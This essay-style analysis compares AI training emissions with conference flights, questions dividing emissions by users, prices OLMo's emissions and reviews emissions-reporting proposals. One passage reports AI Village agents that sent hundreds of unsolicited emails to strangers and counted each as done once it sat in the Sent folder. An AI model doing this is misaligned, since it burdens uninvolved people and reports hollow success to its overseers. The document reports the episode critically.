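Masley argues in his essay on training emissions that this year's NeurIPS conference in Sydney will emit more than training GPT-4 did, yet few people complain about the conference. He puts emissions at 15,000 tonnes for training GPT-4 and 390 tonnes for a full flight from San Francisco to Sydney, so training emitted as much as 38 flights. He assumes the conference will have 15,000 attendees, enough to fill 50 aircraft.

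Those 50 aircraft would emit 19,500 tonnes on the way there. Masley leaves out the return flights, which would double the total to 39,000 tonnes, or 2.6 tonnes per attendee, and strengthen his argument. However, he exaggerates the emissions by assuming that the average attendee comes from as far away as San Francisco. His attendance figure is also a guess, based on about half of the 24,500 people who went to San Diego the year before, and he leaves out the conference's other sites in Atlanta and Paris.

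The table compares several versions of the conference with published estimates for the final training runs of two models, GPT-4 (about 5,200 to 15,000 tonnes) and Grok 4 (about 73,000 to 154,000).

| Conference travel | CO2e (tonnes) | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 aircraft, one way | 19,500 | higher | lower |
| 50 aircraft, return | 39,000 | higher | lower |
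| The same, with non-CO2 effects | 66,000 | higher | lower |
| Sydney, with 5,000–10,000 attendees | 7,500–35,000 | probably higher | lower |
| All three sites | 22,000–65,000 | higher | lower |

The claim therefore holds for GPT-4's final run in nearly every version. It is less certain for the whole GPT-4 project, since the highest estimate including development is about 33,000 tonnes. It fails for Grok 4 in every row. About 59,000 people, more than twice the attendance in San Diego, would have to fly from San Francisco to Sydney and back, at 2.6 tonnes each, to match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

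Epoch AI compares Grok 4's emissions with the yearly emissions of an average Boeing aircraft. It assumes that an aircraft emits a million tonnes over 25 years, or 40,000 tonnes a year, so Grok 4's final run emitted almost as much as four aircraft do in a year. This avoids the confusion between seats and planes, because an aircraft's yearly emissions are hard to mistake for those of one person's trip.

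### When to divide by users

Masley also argues that comparing a model's training with one person's flights makes sense only after dividing the emissions by the number of users. GPT-4's 15,000 tonnes, spread over 100 to 200 million weekly users, come to 75 to 150 grams each, slightly less than manufacturing a CD emits. For a current model, he divides 80,000 tonnes by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and gets 89 grams.

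He writes that he found no other source that did this, but Patterson and colleagues had done so in 2021. They divided the 4.3 tonnes emitted in training GShard, a Google translation model, by 2 billion people and concluded that each person's share was less than the emissions from sending a text message. However, the 2 billion were potential users, and a developer can make any project look harmless by dividing its emissions by everyone who might benefit.

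Masley's figure for Grok 4 has a similar weakness. He divides the model's 154,000 tonnes of emissions by a user base as large as ChatGPT's and gets 171 grams per user. Grok almost certainly has far fewer users. If it had 30 million, each would account for about 5 kilograms, 30 times as much.

The 80,000 tonnes also cover only one final training run, and companies replace their models within months. If OpenAI's research computing emitted 1.1 to 3.6 million tonnes in 2025, as its projected spending suggests, that comes to 1.2 to 4 kilograms for each of its 900 million users. This is 13 to 45 times Masley's figure of 89 grams, but only as much as driving a petrol car for 8 to 25 kilometres.

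For someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, dividing training emissions by the number of users is the right approach. The company trained the model for all its customers, and one person's decision affects at most a small part of the total. Even the per-user share probably overstates that person's effect, because the training has already happened. One more user adds to training emissions only by giving the company more reason to train the next model.

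A laboratory deciding whether to start a training run, by contrast, needs to consider total emissions, because its decision causes or avoids all 80,000 tonnes. The warming will be the same whether the model attracts nine users or 900 million. A regulator considering limits on such runs also needs the total. Aviation emits only about 120 kilograms per person per year when averaged over the world's population, but no government would conclude from this that aviation is too small to regulate. The laboratory and the regulator should treat the number of users as a measure of how many people benefit, rather than divide the emissions by it.

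If a comparison divides training emissions among everyone who uses the model, it should also divide conference emissions among everyone who benefits from the research presented there. Dividing 40,000 tonnes for NeurIPS 2026 by the same 900 million people gives 44 grams each. Masley's conference argument works because it compares two undivided totals.

### One prompt against one flight

Defenders of AI often make the opposite mistake to the one about GPT-3, by comparing the smallest unit of AI use with a large unit of travel. In his cheat sheet, Masley calculates that skipping one flight to Europe prevents the same emissions as skipping 10 million ChatGPT prompts. At 0.28 grams per prompt, this implies 2.8 tonnes for the flight, which is a little high for an economy passenger but plausible. The advice is sound for a person who wants to reduce their own emissions, because giving up text prompts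 would make almost no difference.

The comparison leaves out the number of prompts, so it can't show whether AI's total emissions are large or small. ChatGPT's users send 2.5 billion prompts a day, which is 10 million about every six minutes.

In response to the objection that small amounts add up, Masley argues that they do in absolute terms, but that if prompts are a tiny fraction of each person's emissions, they will be a similarly tiny fraction of the world's. His argument holds for text prompts. At 0.28 grams per message, ChatGPT messages emit about 260,000 tonnes a year, roughly one part in 150,000 of the world's energy-related CO2.

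AI as a whole emits more than 100 times as much as prompts do, because most of its computing goes to other work, as Masley acknowledges. A figure for prompts therefore can't be used to estimate the emissions of AI or of AI research. It also doesn't describe every user, since Couch's day with coding agents emitted about as much as 1,600 of Masley's average prompts.

Both kinds of exaggeration are possible with a single product. Willison's summary of Mistral's study gives 20,400 tonnes for Mistral Large 2 and 1.14 grams for one 400-token response. It would be truthful for a critic to equate the first figure with about 9,700 economy passengers flying from London to Los Angeles and back, or for a defender to equate the second with driving a petrol car for seven metres.

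## Deciding whether an experiment justifies its emissions

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email from an AI agent thanking him for his work. Pike responded furiously on the social network Bluesky, accusing the AI industry of ruining the planet and "spending trillions on toxic, unrecyclable equipment while blowing up society".

### The AI Village emails

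The agent belonged to the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage in which AI agents share a group chat, have their own computers and email accounts, and pursue open-ended goals every weekday. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Sage's record of that week, shows that the ten agents were told to do as many acts of kindness as they could, and that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. The agents instead sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, including one to Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, who replied "Stop." They ticked off each email when it appeared in the Sent folder.

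Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to trace the email Pike received. He sympathised with Pike, but his own objection, unrelated to the environment, was that the agents were wasting the time of people who had no part in the experiment and that Sage was letting them write to strangers without human review.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that Sage gives agents email accounts to see how well they handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes him as calling such observation "generally valuable and important". Hawking was unconvinced, and noted that the agents had raised only $1,984 for charity, a poor return on the cost of training and running the models.

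Sage gave the agents charity as a task, though, to see how they would go about it. The AI Village blog argues that ordinary benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled settings and can't show what an agent does with internet access and a vague goal. The week did produce evidence of this. The agents were skilled enough to find email addresses that programmers had hidden, but didn't consider whether anyone wanted to hear from them. Sage has since made agents ask for approval before they contact people. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that they often overestimated how much their messages would help the recipients.

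People in this dispute mix up the run's own emissions, the industry's total emissions and the worth of the purpose. Sage hasn't published the run's emissions, but its bill gives an upper limit. Binksmith puts the cost of computing and infrastructure at around $10,000 a month in 2026, when the project had more than 15 agents. If all of that money went on H100 GPUs at $1.49 to $2.50 an hour, the project would emit at most 270 to 460 kilograms a week. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the same method gave a limit 20 to 100 times higher than an estimate based on tokens. If the gap is similar here, the week of kindness emitted 3 to 23 kilograms, as much as driving a petrol car about 20 to 140 kilometres.

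Pike was angry at the whole industry, which probably emitted 34 to 52 million tonnes in 2025. Cancelling the AI Village would not have visibly changed that total. The project supports the industry in a small way by paying AI companies for their models, as every other customer does.

The experiment's small emissions don't show whether its purpose was worthwhile. Even a few grams were too many if the emails were useless or worse, but 23 kilograms is a small amount to emit if observing the agents was valuable. Willison's objection holds either way, because Sage could have learned much the same from volunteers who had agreed to receive messages.

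### Whether small emissions need a defence

Some people think AI attracts more suspicion than its emissions deserve. In KQED's *Does AI Have to Be Bad News for the Planet?*, the economist Meghan Busse discusses a poll in which more than 70% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, a higher share than for air travel or meat. She suspects people fear new and unfamiliar things most. She says asking a chatbot for a holiday packing list matters very little compared with how far someone travels and whether they fly. Masley makes a similar complaint about double standards when comparing a conference with GPT-4's training run.

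The usual reply is that a more harmful activity doesn't excuse a less harmful one. A driver can't defend speeding by pointing to someone who drove faster. Tamburrini (2022) gives a version of this argument in *The AI Carbon Footprint and Responsibilities of AI Scientists*: if every community must do its share to limit warming, AI researchers have to cut their emissions whatever airlines do.

Both sides are partly right, because they are answering different questions. Busse is advising people with limited time and willpower who want to reduce their emissions, and they should start with flights, heating, driving and beef. Her advice is about personal use of chatbots, so it doesn't show that any particular experiment is worth running. It does count against a critic who flies to several conferences a year and condemns a colleague's benchmark run on climate grounds alone.

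Busse is more worried about the industry as a whole. In the short run, the rush to power data centres keeps old coal plants open and encourages companies to build gas plants that last 20 or 30 years. In the long run, she worries less about anything that runs on electricity than about air travel, because wind, solar and nuclear power can supply electricity without carbon, but nobody yet has a cheap way to fly without it.

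### Who gains and who pays

People often defend research by saying that the knowledge it produces justifies the resources it uses. *My pitch for the AI Village* makes this case for Sage's project. Its author, who helped come up with the idea and gave $100,000, expects the agents to reveal abilities and habits that nobody thought to test for. The essay also argues that the public will understand AI better by watching agents at work than by reading benchmark scores.

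Several commenters doubted that the project's results would do good. One would rather have spent the money on alignment benchmarks, which test whether AI systems act as people intend. Another feared that AI companies would use the project to measure and improve their agents, speeding up a technology the commenter considers dangerous. The author conceded the risk but thought public awareness outweighed it. For research like this, the good or harm done by the results could easily matter more than the electricity used.

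De Vries-Gao raises a different objection in e-mc2.gr's *AI boom has caused same CO2 emissions in 2025 as New York*, a repost of a Guardian article. He says that society currently bears the environmental harm while technology companies get the benefits, and asks whether that is fair. This objection is strongest against a company that keeps its results secret. The OLMo team released its models openly, so other groups can use them without training their own. If that spared even one group a project of the same size, the release prevented as much in emissions as the OLMo project produced, although free models may also encourage people to run experiments they would otherwise have skipped.

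Open results don't fully answer the objection, because the people who benefit from AI research are often not the people whom climate change harms most. Rigley (2022) criticises Tamburrini for overlooking this, in a summary of his article published under the same title. Each tonne emitted does more harm to poorer communities and countries already facing droughts and floods, and Rigley asks whom exactly AI scientists are responsible to. For example, a better coding agent doesn't help a farmer who loses a harvest. De Vries-Gao's proposal to make companies pay some of the costs would help such people only if the money reached them.

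### Evaluations that others rely on

Testing by outside groups is easier to justify than most experiments, because the results can help people who didn't pay for them, including customers, regulators and rival researchers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes the cost of evaluation as a barrier to accountability. One run of the GAIA benchmark can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget, and testing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost over $150,000. According to the article, if only the leading companies can afford such tests, they will end up judging their own products.

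The same article supplies the best counterargument, which is that much testing only confirms known rankings or repeats what another group has already done.

An experiment's value depends on whether its result could change what anyone does. Suppose a regulator will approve a model unless a test finds a serious flaw. If the model has a 5% chance of having the flaw, and approving it with the flaw would cause $1 million of harm, a test that reliably finds the flaw is worth about $50,000 (0.05 × $1 million). If the regulator has already decided to approve the model, the same test is worth nothing to that decision, however little it emits. Repeating a test can still be worthwhile when the first result was noisy or came from the company selling the model.

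### The duties of AI scientists

Tamburrini tries to work out which part of AI's footprint is the scientists' responsibility. He describes a problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that each can blame another. Scientists can blame companies for demanding more accurate models, and companies can blame electricity suppliers for burning too much fossil fuel. He compares this to the blame-shifting that has often wrecked climate negotiations.

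He would hold scientists accountable for what they control. An experiment's emissions depend partly on the local grid, and its electricity use depends partly on the hardware. The number of arithmetic operations depends on neither, so he adopts a proposal from the Green AI movement to judge researchers by that number. By this measure, a researcher who gets the same result with half the operations has done better, whether the computer is in Sweden or Poland.

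Counting operations separates the duties clearly but can miss most of the emissions. It leaves out the energy that chips use to fetch data from memory, as well as the effect of where a job runs. Moving a job from Poland to Sweden cuts its emissions by about 90%, more than most improvements to a program would. Tamburrini accepts that researchers should also choose efficient data centres, cleaner regions and better times of day, but treats these as additional steps because they depend on information from other people. That information is now easy to find for most grids, so researchers who can choose the region seem to have as much of a duty to choose a cleaner one as to write efficient code.

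Tamburrini suggests encouraging better habits through competitions that reward efficiency as well as accuracy. Contests in chess, Go and robot football have long shaped AI research, and he thinks efficiency contests would attract students and perhaps companies that want lower electricity bills. He also considers compulsory carbon quotas for AI research in case competitions fail. He sees serious drawbacks in quotas, since they would restrict scientific freedom, force someone to decide who gets the limited computing, and might hold back research on saving energy.

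His article repeats the mistaken claim that training one language model emits as much as five cars. The argument about duties doesn't depend on that claim, but the case for quotas looks much weaker with the corrected figure.

### Putting a price on OLMo's emissions

An economist would ask whether an experiment's benefits exceed all its costs, including the harm from its emissions. Economists price that harm using the social cost of carbon, which is the value today, in money, of all the damage one more tonne of CO2 will do worldwide for as long as it affects the climate.

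Estimates of the social cost of carbon vary widely. One major reason is the pure rate of time preference, which sets how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. At 3% a year, harm a century from now counts for about one-nineteenth as much as harm today. At 1% it counts for more than a third, and at 0% it counts in full. Published studies cluster at 0, 1, 1.5 and 3%. *Meta-emulation* (2025), which uses a database of 14,152 estimates from 446 papers, finds that the literature's main assumptions don't match what experts say when surveyed. Ordinary people also differ in their attitudes to time and risk, which *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) uses to calculate a separate value for each of 79,272 survey respondents.

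Estimates also depend on how the world develops. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) calculates the cost to individual countries under several scenarios of future growth. The figures for Afghanistan and Argentina are about twice as high in the worst scenario as in the mildest.

The unit also matters, because both *Meta-emulation* and *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* give values per tonne of carbon, not CO2. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so $700 per tonne of carbon is $191 per tonne of CO2.

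In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a central value of $190 for the damage caused by a tonne of CO2, with alternatives of $120 and $340 for different discount rates. The Trump administration told federal agencies in 2025 to stop using such values unless a law requires them, but this instruction did not include a new estimate of the damage. Kevin Rennert and colleagues, whose 2022 study in *Nature* informed the EPA's work, estimated $185 per tonne, with a range of $44 to $413. The economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated more than $1,000 in a 2024 working paper.

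OLMo emitted 493 tonnes by its developers' count, which implies about $94,000 of damage at the EPA's central value of $190 a tonne. This can be compared with the project's budget, using the cost of renting the same computing as an estimate. OLMo's development runs took 680,000 GPU-hours and a third of the project's electricity, so the whole project took about 2 million GPU-hours. At $1.49 to $2.50 an hour, that would cost $3 million to $5 million, before salaries.

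| Social cost per tonne of CO2 | Damage from 493 tonnes | Share of computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| $44 (Rennert, low) | $22,000 | 0.4–0.7% |
| $120 (EPA, low) | $59,000 | 1.2–2.0% |
| $190 (EPA, central) | $94,000 | 1.9–3.1% |
| $340 (EPA, high) | $168,000 | 3.4–5.6% |
| $413 (Rennert, high) | $204,000 | 4.1–6.8% |
| $1,000 (Bilal and Känzig, rounded) | $493,000 | 10–16% |

If OLMo's true emissions were nearer 850 tonnes, as they would be if the rest of each server used a lot of power, the central estimate of the damage would be about $160,000. The social cost of carbon would have to reach $6,000 to $10,000 per tonne before the damage from 493 tonnes equalled the cost of the computing. For a project like this, climate damage is a real cost but would seldom change the decision, because the expected benefits would have to be barely larger than the budget. For example, counting the climate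 damage would rule out a $5 million project with expected benefits of $5.05 million.

The proportion is similar for experiments of any size, because rent and emissions both grow with GPU-hours. On the Virginia server, one GPU-hour costs $1.49 to $2.50 and does about 4.6 cents of damage at the central value. Flying does far more damage per dollar. The return trip from London to Los Angeles in economy class does about $390 of damage, nearly half the price of an $800 ticket.

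The same arithmetic supports Willison's view of the AI Village. Even at the upper limit of 460 kilograms, the week's emissions would have done about $90 of damage. If 300 people each spent a minute on an unwanted email, and their time was worth $50 an hour, the emails cost them a total of $250.

### What the calculation leaves out

Comparing the damage from an experiment's emissions with its budget shows whether the damage is a large part of the cost, but not whether the experiment is worth doing. A funder's willingness to pay $5 million is weak evidence of the benefit to society, because companies pay for research that mainly takes customers from a rival, and a researcher may run an experiment only because the grant will expire.

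The EPA's central value counts a dollar of loss the same no matter who suffers it. A dollar matters more to a poor person, so giving extra weight to losses in poor countries would produce a higher figure. Some people reject putting a price on the harm at all, because they think nobody may buy the right to harm others who haven't agreed to it and will never receive the money.

The calculation also omits water use, noise and local air pollution, which could add substantially to the harm from a data centre that runs its own gas turbines near a city.

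### When emissions already have a price or a cap

If the government taxes each tonne at its full social cost, the electricity bill already includes the cost of the damage, so adding it separately would count it twice. If the tax is lower, only the difference needs to be added. With a social cost of $190 a tonne and a tax of $70, the unpaid damage from OLMo's 493 tonnes would be about $59,000 (493 × $120). Neither Texas nor Iowa, where the team did most of its training, taxes carbon from power stations, so other people bore the full $94,000.

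A cap works differently because it limits total emissions. The European Union caps emissions from power stations, large factories and flights within Europe, and makes their operators hand in a permit for each tonne. When an experiment in Poland uses more electricity, the power station needs more permits, which leaves fewer for everyone else. In theory, this raises the permit price without changing total emissions, but the EU adjusts the supply of permits over time, so extra demand today can still change the total.

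An experiment run in Europe may therefore do less harm than you would estimate from the grid's carbon intensity, and a short flight from Paris to Vienna may do less harm than you would estimate from the fuel it burns. This doesn't apply to most long-haul flights out of Europe, because the EU's emissions cap doesn't cover them.

### What papers report

Supporters of Green AI want papers to state how much computing a result took, including the runs used for tuning. Readers could then see whether a new method is better or just used more computing, and groups with small budgets could compete on efficiency.

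Few researchers report their emissions. Tamburrini cites a sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019, of which 45 gave a running time, one measured energy and none gave a carbon figure. McGinness and colleagues surveyed all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. About 40% reported their computing costs in some form, but only about 1% mentioned environmental impact.

McGinness and colleagues used language models to read the papers in this survey. They tested eight models on 200 papers, found that the five strongest agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and used the smallest of those five for the rest. They compared the models' answers with each other instead of with a human reader's. Mentions of the environment are so rare that wrongly answering "yes" for 1% of papers would make the measured share twice the true one. Even so, a share of 2% or 3% would still be very low.

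McGinness and colleagues propose that every submission should state the CO2 its experiments emitted. They expect this to change behaviour, much as keeping a food diary changes what people eat, but offer no evidence beyond the analogy. They also acknowledge that it could penalise researchers who have old hardware or live where the grid is dirty. The figures would also be hard to compare between papers unless everyone accounted for failed runs, idle time and the power used by the rest of the server in the same way. Reporting the whole project's GPU-hours, chip type and location would be more useful, because readers could then calculate emissions using their preferred method.

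Santosh, Baride and Rizk (2026), in *AI-CARE*, propose plotting each model's performance against its emissions, which shows at a glance where a small gain in accuracy costs a lot of carbon. They also combine the two into a single score, after rescaling both from 0 to 1 across the models in the comparison:

Score = α × performance + (1 − α) × (1 − emissions)

The weight α is normally 0.5. The plot is more trustworthy than the score, because the rescaling makes each score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A is 90% accurate and emits 10 kilograms, while model B is 85% accurate and emits 5. Both score 0.5. Adding a third model that is also 85% accurate but emits 100 kilograms raises A's score to 0.97 and leaves B's at 0.5.

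### Choosing the smallest adequate model

McGinness and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing between models, which they call the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job". A researcher tests several models, finds the most accurate, and keeps any other whose accuracy is within the combined uncertainty of the two:

Gap in accuracy ≤ √(uncertainty of best² + uncertainty of other²)

The researcher then uses the acceptable model that needs the least computing or emits the least. In this invented example, three models each answer the same number of randomly chosen questions, and the uncertainty is the standard error of each score.

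| Model | Accuracy | CO2e for the job (kg) | Gap to best (points) | Allowed gap, 225 questions | Allowed gap, 36 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Medium | 88% | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| Small | 84% | 0.5 | 6 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

With 225 questions, the medium model passes and the small one fails, so the researcher uses the medium model and cuts emissions by 80%. With only 36 questions, the small model passes too, although its accuracy hasn't changed. This happens because failing to find a difference counts, under the rule, as proof that no important difference exists.

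Medical researchers avoid this error by deciding in advance how much worse a cheaper treatment may be, and accepting it only if the evidence rules out a larger gap. If the limit here were 3 percentage points, it would take about 5,300 questions to show with 95% confidence that the medium model met it. The analyst would need fewer if they compared the two models' answers question by question. The extra testing also produces emissions, so it makes sense only when the job is much larger than the test.

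Another weakness in how McGinness and colleagues used the rule is that their statistical test compared how often each model answered "yes" to questions about the papers, not how often it was right. Two models that each said "yes" for 40 papers out of 200 would look the same, even if they had picked completely different papers. The high agreement between the models makes such an extreme case unlikely. The rule did keep the study's footprint small, at 2.49 kilograms in total.

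### Reporting duties

In its 2025 paper checklist, NeurIPS asked authors what hardware their experiments used, how long they ran, and whether the whole project, including failed experiments, took more computing than the paper described. The checklist had no question about energy use or emissions.

The European Union's legal requirements go furthest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this information to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and it excuses most freely released open models from this documentation requirement. The requirement therefore doesn't apply to most academic experiments and probably wouldn't apply to a new project like OLMo.
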